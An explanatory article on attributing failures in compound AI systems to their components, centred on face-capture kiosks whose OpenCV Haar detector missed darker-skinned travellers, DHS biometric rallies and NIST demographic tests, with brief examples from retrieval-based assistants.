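# Finding which component caused a failure in a compound AI system

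## Compound AI systems, their components and two ways of testing them

A compound AI system produces its result through several interacting parts, at least one of which is a trained model. When such a system fails or harms someone, an auditor has to work out which part was responsible, which engineers call failure attribution. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024), Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues defined the term "compound AI system" and contrasted it with a single AI model, such as one that only predicts the next piece of a text. They reported that colleagues at the data company Databricks had found that 60% of applications built on language models also retrieved documents, and that 30% ran in chains of several steps.

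A face recognition gate is an older kind of compound system. It checks a traveller's face against the picture in their passport. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021), the international standard for testing such systems, sets out the usual steps. A camera takes a picture. Software finds the face in it, extracts the features that distinguish one face from another, and checks that the quality is good enough. If it is not, the gate may ask for another picture. A matcher then compares the features with those from the passport and gives a similarity score. The gate opens if the score is above a threshold.

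The other example is an assistant that answers employees' questions about company rules. A language model turns the question into a search query, a search program (the retriever) returns passages from the company's documents, and the model uses those passages to write an answer. The model may also call tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

A component is a part that someone can replace or test separately, such as the camera, the detector that finds the face, the matcher, the retriever, the model or a tool. A stage is the point in the processing order at which a component acts. At the gate, components and stages match almost one to one. In the assistant, one model acts at two stages, first writing the query and later the answer. If the model also decides when to call a tool, the order can change from one run to the next. How finely to divide a system is partly a matter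 of choice. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats every component as a system in its own right, and stops dividing where nobody can see further inside or has a reason to. For example, the airport would treat a face detector that arrives as sealed software as one component, while the company that wrote it would divide it into many.

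### Failure and harm

Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the supposed cause of an error. If the detector misses a face, the detector has failed, but for the gate as a whole the miss is only an error. Many errors never lead to a failure of the whole system. In this case, the camera may take a second picture in which the detector finds the face, and the traveller walks through without noticing.

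Harm is distinct from failure. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, lists as harms injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines an event that leads to one of these harms as an AI incident, and an event that plausibly could, including a near miss, as an AI hazard. The definition covers the "development, use or malfunction" of a system, so a system can cause harm while working exactly as specified. For example, a gate that has to admit 97% of travellers may meet that target even if most of the people it turns away belong to one ethnic group. Whether the gate has also failed depends on what one takes its function to be. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that described its function badly.

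### Component tests and end-to-end tests

In a component test, the tester runs one part on inputs they supply. They might give the matcher pairs of stored photographs, or give the retriever questions whose right passages they already know. In an end-to-end test, the tester runs the whole system and scores only the final result, such as how many volunteers the gate admits or how many of the assistant's answers are right.

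Biometrics, the field that includes face and fingerprint recognition, has the most settled vocabulary for these kinds of testing. ISO and IEC distinguish three types of test, which differ mainly in how much the tester holds fixed.

| | Technology test | Scenario test | Operational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs | One or more algorithms, on stored samples | A complete system, in a mock-up of its intended use | A complete system, at its real site |
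| People | None present; recordings only | Recruited volunteers | The real users |
| What the tester holds fixed | The samples | The surroundings and, usually, what people do | Almost nothing |
| True identities | Known, apart from labelling errors | Known | Often hard to establish |
| Repeatable | Yes | Nearly, with good control | No |

A technology test is a component test. Its fixed set of pictures allows a fair comparison between matchers, but it misses failures to capture a picture, because every picture in the set was captured successfully. Scenario and operational tests include the camera, the signs on the floor and users who stand in the wrong place. *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier scenario tests consistently found the largest source of error before the matcher,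 in failure to acquire, where the system never obtains a usable picture and so makes no comparison. The paper also gives two limits of testing at the real site. Privacy rules restrict what testers may learn about the users, and so many conditions vary at once that the effect of any one is hard to isolate.

### What it means for a component to cause a failure

The usual way to test whether a component caused a failure is to ask whether the failure would still have happened if the component had worked correctly. If not, lawyers and philosophers call the component's malfunction a but-for cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) traces the modern view of causation to David Hume and the but-for version to David Lewis.

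Suppose the assistant gives an employee the wrong number of leave days, and the auditor finds in the log that the retriever returned last year's rules. The auditor substitutes the current rules, runs the model again and gets the right number. The retriever's mistake was therefore a but-for cause of the wrong answer. This case is easy because everyone agrees on what the retriever should have returned. But a component that writes a plan may have a hundred acceptable outputs, and the verdict can depend on which one the auditor chooses. In *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, a paper on robots run by large trained models, Ko (2026) requires that the substitute be something the component could really have produced. An impossible value might prevent the accident only because it puts the robot into a state it would never enter. Ko also assumes that an investigator can replay the incident exactly. But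 a language model may answer the same question differently on two runs, so one successful rerun is weak evidence, and the auditor needs many.

The but-for question can miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same result. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) illustrates this with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have broken it anyway, so the but-for test wrongly excludes Suzy's throw as a cause. The same thing can happen at the gate. The camera takes a very dark picture and the detector finds no face in it. Had the detector found the face, the matcher would have rejected such a poor picture, and the traveller would still be outside. Ko uses a definition of Halpern's that holds fixed what the backup actually did. The matcher rejected nobody, since it never received a picture, and with that held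 fixed, the detector's miss counts as a cause. Ko warns that repairing a cause found this way will not by itself prevent the failure, and some faults do need repair in two places at once.

Chockler and Halpern also replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the one in question. A voter on the winning side of a 6–5 election has degree 1. In an 11–0 election, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter has degree 1/6. The detector with one matcher behind it has degree 1/2.

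None of this depends on where the failure appeared. *Causality and Decision-making* (2025) describes a web service whose front end displays an error because the login service has failed and the profile service has timed out, both as a result of a misconfigured user database. Correcting the database configuration restores the other services and the front end. A user who reports that the front end is broken describes the screen accurately but hasn't identified the component that needs repair. Tracing the failure back to the earliest component that failed its check is more reliable, but it can still be wrong. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) point out in *SETA* that an even earlier component may have made an error too subtle for its own check to catch.

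Blame is different again because it depends on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor perhaps does not deserve blame if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. In law, blame may depend instead on what the doctor should have known. In their other example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle bears full responsibility for the death and the other nine bear none, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Finding that the detector caused a failure at the gate therefore does not settle whether to blame its programmers, the firm that built it into the gate, or the buyer. Cook and colleagues remark that buyers of biometric systems generally do not ask how well the face detection works.

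### The same matcher error rate, five times the failures

Error rates for a single component can mislead even when they are correct. For example, the gate might screen two groups of 1,000 people, all of whom it should admit.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who approach the gate | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lost at capture | 10 | 100 |
| People who reach the matcher | 990 | 900 |
| Wrong rejections by the matcher | 10 | 9 |
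| Matcher's error rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Failure rate of the whole system | 2.0% | 10.9% |

The matcher's rate has as its denominator only the people who reached the matcher. That is the correct way to calculate it. ISO/IEC require testers to leave failures to acquire out of the matcher's error rates, since the matcher never processed those pictures, and to include them in the false reject rate, which describes the whole system. If each person gets one attempt, the two are related by

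FRR = FTAR + FNMR × (1 − FTAR)

where FRR is the false reject rate, FTAR the failure-to-acquire rate and FNMR the false non-match rate, meaning the matcher's wrong rejections. For group A this gives 0.01 + 0.0101 × 0.99 = 0.020, and for group B 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.109. (With real data, ten errors would be too few to call the matcher's two rates equal. By the standard's rule of thumb it takes at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate lies within 30% of the observed one.) A later part of the same standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024), deals with differences between demographic groups, and it covers failures to acquire as well as recognition errors.

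The tenth of group B lost at capture will tend to be people whose pictures came out dark, blurred or at a bad angle. Such pictures are also hard to match, so losing them makes the matcher's test easier in group B than it would have been if everyone had got through.

Suppose the operator installs a better detector, which finds 90 of the 100 missing faces, and the matcher wrongly rejects 30 of those 90. The matcher's errors in group B rise from 9 in 900 to 39 in 990, or 3.9%, nearly four times the rate for group A. Yet the number of people in group B whom the whole system fails drops from 109 to 49. An auditor who tested only the matcher would report a new unfairness, even though 60 more people in the group now get through the gate. The but-for question and a simple count also give different results here, because the old detector lost 100 people but finding 90 of them let only 60 through. Conversely,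 a stricter quality check makes a matcher look more accurate by sending it fewer people. For that reason, ISO/IEC require testers to calculate the acquisition and matching rates at the same quality settings.

### Two opposite mistakes

An end-to-end test of the original gate would reveal the harm, a failure rate of 10.9% against 2.0%, but not which component caused it. The operator might well replace the matcher, the part most people think of as face recognition, but even a perfect matcher would only reduce group B's failure rate from 10.9% to 10.0%.

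Testers of language-model systems face the same difficulty. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, notes that one end-to-end task can take hours to run and still leave the developer unsure whether to repair the tools, the checking program or the way the system splits up the work. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes eight language-model agents working in sequence and acknowledges that no user outcome can be traced to a single agent, though its logs provide separate evidence on three of them. The paper treats this as a general limit on evaluating composed language-model systems, which seems too pessimistic for systems that keep good records. At the gate, a tester who records the step at which each person drops out can calculate a rate for every stage from the same run.

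The opposite mistake is to test each part alone, find that each passes, and conclude that the system works. Chowdhury and D'Souza argue that isolated tests cannot detect faults that arise between components or trace an error from one component to the next. The test inputs may also be easier than those the system receives in use. Cook and colleagues studied a travel kiosk that used a type of face detector that could handle carefully posed portraits, but it missed many darker-skinned people at the kiosk.

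*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) opens with an assistant whose answers got worse for eleven days while every health check passed. A rebuild of the document index had changed its similarity scores, and 40% of the passages the retriever returned were irrelevant. The story is more an illustration than evidence, since the paper names no system and draws many of its incidents from anonymised company reports. The health checks were also poor component tests, because they measured speed, error messages and uptime. Scoring the retriever on the relevance of its passages would have caught the problem.

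Another of their incidents is harder to catch that way. Retrievers of this kind use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A scheduled job re-indexed a company's documents with a new embedding model, while the part that encoded users' questions kept using the old one. Each model could have passed a test of its own, but their lists were not comparable with each other. As a result, the assistant wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

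## Two face-capture kiosks and the detector that missed darker-skinned people

The travel kiosk that missed many darker-skinned people was one of two that Cook and colleagues tested at a laboratory in Maryland, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Both kiosks were already in limited use, and the team wanted to know whether they were ready for more sites. The paper doesn't name the kiosks, and calls them System A and System B. In this test, each kiosk only had to return one usable picture of the person standing in front of it, without comparing faces.

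The same 624 volunteers used both kiosks. System A failed to acquire a picture of 2 of them (0.32%), and System B failed for 44 (7.05%).

This was a scenario test, like those DHS had run in its biometric "rallies" since 2018. The volunteers stood on a marked spot, as travellers would. System A gave all its instructions automatically. System B had an operator, who started the capture and told people when it was over but did not answer questions. Each kiosk then ran its own quality check on the picture, and Cook and colleagues counted a failed check as a failure to acquire.

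One person failed at both kiosks, one failed only at System A, and 43 failed only at System B. If the kiosks were equally good, the 44 people who failed at just one of them should split about evenly. By the paper's calculation, the probability of a split as uneven as 43 to 1 is less than one in a billion. Everyone used System A first, which is a weakness in the design. But practice should have helped people at System B, so the order probably doesn't explain why System B did worse.

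### Who failed at System B

The 44 failures were unevenly distributed. For each characteristic, the table gives the groups with the lowest and highest failure rates at System B.

| Characteristic | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Head covering | 4.59% (without) | 24.05% (with) |
| Skin lightness | 0.00% (readings of 53.7 to 55.2) | 17.74% (readings of 21.1 to 33.4) |
| Glasses | 3.26% (without) | 15.38% (with) |
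| Age | 4.40% (31 to 45) | 11.31% (61 and over) |
| Race | 4.02% (White) | 9.40% (Black) |
| Sex | 4.82% (women) | 9.59% (men) |
| Height | 5.73% (54 to 64 inches) | 9.23% (over 70 inches) |

Another table in the paper, which counts the people with glasses and head coverings, appears to have its yes and no columns swapped. As printed, 429 people wore glasses at System B, and their 15.38% failure rate would mean 66 failures, more than the 44 that occurred. If 195 people wore glasses, the rates give 30 failures among them and 14 among the other 429, which adds up to 44. By the same check, 79 people wore a head covering and 545 did not.

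These characteristics also overlap. Older people are more likely to wear glasses, and men are taller on average, so a high failure rate among men could really be an effect of something else. To separate them, Cook and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of failure while the others stay the same. They began with all seven characteristics and kept those that improved the model's fit by enough to justify the extra complexity. Four survived:

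log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.23 − 0.63 L + 0.52 A + 1.90 H + 1.92 G

Here p is the probability that System B fails to acquire the person. L and A are skin lightness and age, measured in standard deviations from the average volunteer. H is 1 for someone with a head covering and 0 otherwise, and G is defined the same way for glasses. A person of average age and skin lightness, with neither glasses nor a head covering, has a log-odds of −4.23, which is a failure probability of 1.43%. Glasses add 1.92 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to 9.04%. A head covering without glasses raises it to 8.89%. With neither, a person of average age would have a failure probability of 0.45% with the lightest skin in the sample and 8.03% with the darkest.

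That 8.03% is well below the table's 17.74% because it describes someone of average age with a bare head and no glasses, while the 17.74% covers everyone in the darkest band. For a person wearing glasses, the equation gives about 38% with the darkest skin and about 3% with the lightest. Those two figures are somewhat uncertain because the sample had few such people and the model assumes that glasses multiply the odds of failure by the same factor for everyone.

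The selection rule, the Bayesian information criterion, dropped sex, height and race from the model, but this does not prove that they have no effect. With 624 people, the rule keeps a characteristic only if its estimated effect is roughly two and a half standard errors from zero, which is hard to reach with only 44 failures.

### Skin lightness and race

According to the paper, lightness predicted failure better than race probably because failure depends on how skin interacts with the camera's optics. A camera records reflected light, and the amount of light skin reflects varies widely among people who describe themselves as Black, and among those who describe themselves as White. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) mentions that researchers had already suggested replacing race categories with skin tone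 in studies of this kind.

Cook and colleagues measured each volunteer's skin tone on the day of the test with a colorimeter, an instrument that reads colour directly from the skin. They took readings on both temples, on a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white. If they had estimated skin tone from the kiosk's photographs instead, a badly lit picture would have made a person look darker, and the measure would have included part of the fault they were looking for.

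The comparison was slightly biased against race as a predictor, though. Most racial groups in the sample were small, so the team merged everyone who was neither Black nor White into a single "Other" category. The resulting three categories also need two parameters where skin lightness needs one, and the selection rule penalizes each parameter. Still, lightness outperformed race in both of the later analyses of separate detectors, so the finding doesn't depend on System B alone.

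The optical explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the lighting or the camera settings. A separate study of face matching, *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025), found that controlling the brightness of facial skin in the pictures narrowed the gap between two demographic groups' matching scores by about 30% to 58%. This is at best indirect evidence for the optical explanation, because a detector works differently from a matcher.

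### Swapping the detector

System B found faces with two Haar cascades from OpenCV, a free image-processing library, one for the whole face and one for the eyes. A Haar cascade, a method that dates from 2001, compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles within one small window of the picture at a time. In a face, for instance, the band across the eyes is usually darker than the cheeks below it. The program discards a window as soon as it fails one of a series of such checks, which makes the method fast enough for cheap hardware. System A used a proprietary detector whose maker has not disclosed how it works.

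Cook and colleagues suspected the detector. They reasoned that if it was at fault, it should also miss the same kinds of people in pictures from another kiosk. So they ran a substitution test on stored pictures, using the 622 that System A had acquired and the enrolment pictures that staff had taken of all 624 volunteers before the kiosk test. For the enrolment pictures, people faced the camera in front of a grey background, with a neutral expression and without glasses or head coverings, much as they would for an identity document.

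The team ran three detectors on each set. The first was OpenCV's Haar cascade for faces. The second, from another free library called Dlib, recognises faces by the directions of the edges in a picture. The third was a small neural network, also run in OpenCV. It was newer than the other two but not state of the art, since its files came from an online repository last updated in 2018. A detection counted only if the box enclosed the eyes, nose and mouth, and two reviewers checked the boxes independently.

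| Share of faces missed | OpenCV Haar cascade | Dlib | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment pictures (624) | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| System A's pictures (622) | 8.36% | 4.02% | 0.00% |

The OpenCV detector missed the faces of 2 people in the enrolment pictures and 52 in System A's, and Dlib missed 25 in System A's. The neural network missed none in either set, although with 622 pictures a true miss rate of up to about 0.5% could still produce no misses. Every picture contained a face, so the test could not show whether a detector would report faces in empty scenes.

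These six numbers show a clear interaction between the detector and the pictures. The neural network missed no one in the enrolment pictures, which were posed portraits. Switching only the detector to OpenCV raised the miss rate to 0.32%, and switching only to the kiosk's pictures left it at zero. Switching both raised it to 8.36%, or about one person in twelve.

Under the but-for test, the detector and the pictures both caused those 52 misses, because changing either would have prevented nearly all of them. The paper emphasizes the detector, which is reasonable as advice about what to repair. An operator can install different software overnight, but getting pictures like those in the enrolment set would require stopping every traveller, posing them and asking them to take off their glasses, which would slow down a kiosk built for speed. Removing glasses alone would not have been enough,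 because the regression for the OpenCV detector still gives a 24.34% miss rate for a person with the darkest skin who wears neither glasses nor a head covering. The enrolment set also differed in background, pose and human supervision, and the study can't separate their effects.

### Why System B's own pictures were unsuitable

Cook and colleagues decided not to test the other detectors on System B's pictures because those pictures were a biased sample, taken only of people whose faces System B's detector had found. The sample included too few dark-skinned people and too few people in glasses, so the test would have been easier and the OpenCV detector would have looked much better than it was. System A's pictures did not have this problem, since it had lost only two people.

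A forensic study shows how large this kind of selection can be. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) tested face recognition programs on computer-generated people in passport photos, simulated security-camera stills and video. At its default minimum face size, one commercial program found no face in 22% of the images. Lowering the minimum cut this to 3.3%. Most of the lost images were small faces from the security cameras and videos, so an evaluator who kept the default would have unknowingly removed the hardest images and measured the matcher on the rest.

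The objection applies to the pictures that System B accepted, but the paper says System B also returned many pictures that then failed its quality check. The paper does not report running the neural network on these rejected pictures, which were the most informative in the study. If the network had found a face in 40 of them, the detector would have been a but-for cause of nearly all the failures at the detection step. If it had found faces in only ten, System B's camera or lighting would have been a more likely cause.

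### How much of System B's failure the detector explains

Instead, the study shows a resemblance between two patterns of failure, which the next table compares. Except in the first row, the figures are the regressions' estimates for someone who is average in other respects and wears neither glasses nor a head covering, unless the row is about one of those items.

| | System B, as tested | OpenCV detector on System A's pictures |
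|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate | 7.05% | 8.36% |
| Lightest to darkest skin | 0.45% to 8.03% | 0.28% to 24.34% |
| Without and with glasses | 1.43% and 9.04% | 1.79% and 11.88% |
| Without and with a head covering | 1.43% and 8.89% | 1.79% and 7.27% |
| Youngest to oldest | 0.53% to 4.40% | Age not in the model |

The range quoted in the paper's abstract, 0.28% to 24.34%, is for the simulated combination in the right-hand column, but a reader could easily take it for the failure rate of the deployed kiosk. System B's own range is much narrower. The 24.34% figure is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

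The similarity in the rows for glasses and head coverings is good evidence for the detector, because a different cause would have had no particular reason to produce it. Dlib shows what a different fault looks like. On the same pictures, the strongest influence on its misses was height, with an estimated rate of 0.02% for the shortest volunteers and 22.80% for the tallest. Glasses made too little difference for the model to include them. (A developer who replaced the OpenCV detector with Dlib would have halved the total number of misses, but tall people would have had a new reason to complain.)

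Older people failed more often at System B, but the final model of the OpenCV detector did not include age, and Cook and colleagues conclude that the detector may not account for the age effect. The simulation used only the face cascade, so the effect could have come from System B's eye detector. It could also have come from something else about the system, such as the way older people followed its instructions. An age effect in a detector would not be surprising. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, a 2022 benchmark of commercial and academic detectors on deliberately degraded pictures, generally found more errors for older people, people with darker skin and people who looked masculine.

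The disagreement over age may also be less serious than it looks. In System B's model, the age effect is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. If the effect in the simulation had been slightly weaker, the selection rule would have removed age from the model, and the paper does not print estimates for the characteristics it removed.

A bigger gap in the argument is that similar totals do not show that the same people failed. System B failed on 44 people and the simulation failed on 52, but the paper never reports how many people were in both groups. It reports that overlap for Systems A and B, and could have counted it here from the same records. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, about four people would be in both by chance. An overlap of 30 would have been strong evidence that the detector caused most of System B's failures. The regressions partly fill this gap by showing that similar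 kinds of people failed, but two detectors could both do badly with glasses and dark skin and still miss different individuals.

The study showed that using System B's kind of face detector with System A's camera would lose many more people. It did not test whether a better detector would stop the losses on System B. The detector was still probably the main cause, because it was a known part of System B, produced a similar failure rate on another kiosk's pictures, and did worst with nearly the same people. But the data can't show how many of the 44 a new detector would have saved. The simulation also allowed only one stored picture per person, whereas a working kiosk can be programmed to try again.

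### Why nobody had caught it earlier

Cook and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier technology tests of System B might have missed the problem. The test pictures may have been too easy, like the enrolment set, on which the same detector missed only two faces. Or the people in them may have been mostly light-skinned, so that a low overall miss rate hid a high rate among the few dark-skinned people. For example, if a detector misses 0.5% of light-skinned people and 10% of dark-skinned people, and one picture in twenty shows a dark-skinned person, the overall miss rate is just under 1%. Both explanations are conjectures, because the paper has no record of what the developer tested.

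The detector was easy to overlook. Most research on demographic differentials in face recognition concerns the matcher, and developers tend to use whichever detector is easiest to get. OpenCV's detector is in many beginners' tutorials, and programmers download the library's Python version more than half a million times a day. Auditors also have little evidence of detection failures, because the matcher's error rates exclude them. When detection fails at the airport, staff check the passport by hand, and the only record of a difference between groups may be who had to wait.

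The paper recommends that software libraries phase out older detectors once a better one is just as easy to use. OpenCV is making a change of this kind. In slides on version 5 of its library, OpenCV (2025) listed the Haar detectors among the parts to move into a separate package of extra modules, and advised developers to use deep learning for detection instead. The slides describe this as tidying the library and do not mention skin colour. The move makes the old detector less convenient but doesn't remove it. OpenCV's tutorial on Haar cascades still shows how to find faces with them, using files that readers now have to fetch from the extra modules. The move also doesn't change kiosks that already run an older version.

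### The same stage in a TSA prototype

In January 2025 DHS published a report on its own uses of face recognition that described a weakness at the same stage in a prototype for PreCheck. PreCheck is the US Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) airport screening programme for travellers it has vetted in advance. Before any matching, an algorithm checked that the photo contained a face. According to the passages quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*, this algorithm was accurate 88% to 97% of the time, depending on skin tone and on self-reported race, gender and age. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that success was lower for volunteers with darker skin.

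The matcher worked well. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports overall success rates of 93% for capturing a face and more than 99% for matching it. Multiplying these rates implies that about 92% of people would pass both steps without help. Nearly all the others failed at capture, before the matcher received a picture. The article's headline is true of the matcher and of the systems already in full operation, but a traveller at the prototype would have needed help about one time in twelve.

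It is unclear whether the prototype was System B. System B's overall success rate was also 93%, and DHS paid for that study too, but Cook and colleagues concealed the names of their systems, and a matching percentage is not enough to identify one. The prototype is better treated as a second example of the same kind of failure. Less is known about its cause, because the press accounts do not name the algorithm or describe a substitution test.

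Automatic capture does not have to fail this way. The same report describes a test with over 1,600 volunteers in which TSA's regular identity-checking machines captured and matched faces more than 99% of the time. The matching rate was still lowest, at 98%, for volunteers who described themselves as Black.

TSA first responded at the prototype by letting staff take the photo manually, which added two or three seconds. This was a quick and sensible fix for travellers, but it left the detector unchanged. After that, an end-to-end test that scored only whether people got through would show almost no difference between groups. To see the difference, an auditor would have to count how often staff used the manual step, and for whom. DHS said that TSA would test new detection algorithms and introduce them later in 2025. In January 2026 TSA announced that it would extend the programme, by then called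 Touchless ID, from 15 airports to 65, according to Aviation Week's *TSA Expanding Touchless Facial Recognition To 65 Airports*.

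## Camera, picture quality or matching software: tests of face recognition since 2018

At the TSA prototype, face capture failed far more often than matching. To find out whether other systems share that weakness, testers must vary the camera and the matcher separately across many products. DHS has done this in its Biometric Technology Rallies, held at the Maryland laboratory since 2018. Volunteers pass through a mock checkpoint built for speed, with no staff to help them. Sirotin and Vemury (2021), who worked on the rallies, report that DHS had tested more than 200 combinations of capture system and matcher by late 2021.

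### One matcher and eleven capture systems

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) analysed the 2018 rally in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*. The rally used eleven capture systems and one matcher, as Sirotin and Vemury make clear, so it was a substitution test of the camera. The "eleven commercial systems" in the paper's subtitle are these capture systems, though the phrase could suggest eleven matchers.

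The team looked at the similarity score the matcher gave to two pictures of the same person. People with lighter skin tended to get higher scores, and the size of this effect depended on which system took the picture. The matcher was the same throughout, so it can't explain why the effect was larger with some cameras than with others. It may still be partly responsible, because a more tolerant matcher might have worked well with pictures from all eleven systems. A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, a person whose score drops from 0.93 to 0.88 is still accepted.

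The stored picture also affects the scores. Men scored higher than women when the matcher compared the new picture with one from an earlier day, but not when both came from the same day. Sirotin and Vemury found something similar in the next two rallies. Gender affected the scores in 46% of their statistical models with older stored pictures, and less than half as often with good same-day pictures. They suggest that people's appearance changes over time, and that women's changes more. An auditor who saw only the scores would probably have blamed the matcher for a difference that came largely from the age of the photographs. However, the same-day pictures were also of high quality, which may explain part of the reduction in gender's effect.

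### Crossing cameras with matchers

Later rallies paired each camera with several matchers, because a tester with only one matcher can't tell whether a fault would persist with another. If results for dark-skinned volunteers are poor with one camera regardless of the matcher, the camera needs repair. If they are poor with one matcher regardless of the camera, the matcher needs repair. If they are poor only when a particular camera and matcher are used together, there is an interaction effect, and replacing either part would help.

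Sirotin and Vemury analysed 148 pairs from the 2019 and 2020 rallies, which had 422 and 560 volunteers. For each pair they fitted a model that predicted a person's score from characteristics such as age, height, glasses, race and skin lightness, and dropped the characteristics that didn't improve it. Skin lightness remained in 61% of the models and race in only 6%, and every model that included race also included lightness.

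DHS later extended the analysis to 158 pairs from 2019 to 2021, with 949 different volunteers. Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* reports that glasses lowered the scores in 96% of the pairs, being a woman in about three quarters, and darker skin in 57%. (*Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design* (Vemury and Sirotin, 2022) gives the count for skin tone as 85 of 158, or 54%.) Glasses cover part of the face, so it makes sense that they lowered the scores in nearly every pair. Skin tone had no such effect in more than 40% of the pairs, which suggests that a buyer can avoid it by choosing the right equipment.

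These percentages can't show which equipment to avoid. The 158 pairs share cameras and matchers, so their results are not independent. In a rally with five cameras and ten matchers, one bad camera spoils ten pairs and one bad matcher spoils five. The same overall percentage could therefore come from a few bad cameras or from many bad matchers. But Vemury and Sirotin add that the link between skin tone and score varied from one capture system to another, as it had in 2018, which points towards the cameras.

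### Three quarters of the errors in 2021

The 2021 rally had that design, with five capture systems, ten matchers and 601 volunteers. According to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022), about three quarters of the errors occurred during image capture and one quarter during matching. On average, the 50 combinations correctly identified 95% of people without masks and 86% of people with them. They identified 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of people with darker skin, so they failed more than twice as often for people with darker skin.

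The best combination of camera and matcher made no errors on people with dark skin. Paravision announced that its matcher was one of those that had identified people of every skin tone without error, with pictures from the most accurate camera. That result applies to the matcher and camera together, so a buyer who installed the same matcher with a worse camera would have no reason to expect it.

The three-quarters figure counts errors at the step where they appeared, which is not always the step that caused them. If a camera takes a dark picture and the matcher rejects it, the error counts as a matching error, although a better camera would have prevented it. Such cases make the figure understate the camera's share of errors. The figure can also overstate that share, when software at the capture step rejects a good picture.

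Vemury and Sirotin found that commercial cameras often reproduced skin colour wrongly, or made the picture too dark or too bright. They trace part of this to the printed colour cards that engineers use to calibrate cameras. The facial skin of more than 1,000 volunteers at the laboratory ranged in lightness from 23 to 66, on the scale used in the kiosk study. The skin-coloured squares on one classic card run only from 36 to 65, so an engineer could adjust a camera to reproduce every square correctly and still not know how it would handle the darkest skin in the sample. Other cards reach darker values but include squares lighter than any face. The explanation is plausible, but the slides include no test in which a better card improved matching.

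### Mugshots and border photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the pictures fixed and changes the matcher. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. The pictures came from four US government collections: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers taken at the border. The first three mostly met the standards for portraits. The border pictures often did not, because officers had little time and poor surroundings.

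Each submission included its own face detector and feature extractor, and NIST tested the bundle as one component.

A false negative occurs when the algorithm fails to recognise two pictures of the same person. The groups with the highest false negative rates differed between collections. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates, while Asian people and American Indians had the highest. In the border pictures, the rates were generally highest for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Grother and colleagues attribute this difference to picture quality, since police took the mugshots with a setup designed to give good pictures of people of every race.

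Switching from mugshots to border pictures also changed the people photographed, so it isn't a clean substitution test. The mugshots, from the United States, were labelled by race, and the border pictures by country of birth. Grother and colleagues also warn that the mugshot result might reflect how many years had passed between a person's two photographs. Another comparison in their study is closer to a clean test. When the algorithms compared two application photographs, errors were so rare that differences between groups were hard to measure. Errors were more common when the algorithms compared an application photograph with a border picture. One picture in each pair was still an application photograph, so the lower quality of the border picture is the most likely explanation.

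The choice of matcher still mattered a lot. False negative rates ranged from under 0.5% to over 10% depending on the algorithm, and when an algorithm makes few errors, its error rates can differ only slightly between groups. NIST's position on pictures has not changed since. In *FRTE Demographics*, a results page with tables last updated in March 2025, NIST says a photographer can create a difference between groups, for example by underexposing dark skin or overexposing fair skin, or by leaving the camera at one height so that it photographs very tall and very short people at an angle.

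### Why better pictures don't remove false positives

A false positive is the opposite error, in which the algorithm mistakes two people for the same person. It would let an impostor through the gate, and in a police search it can make an innocent person a suspect. Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

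Some of the largest differences between groups were in the good application photographs. False positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. All the algorithms processed the same photographs, so the photographs can't explain why these algorithms differed from the others. This is strong evidence that the algorithms were responsible, probably because of the pictures their developers trained them on.

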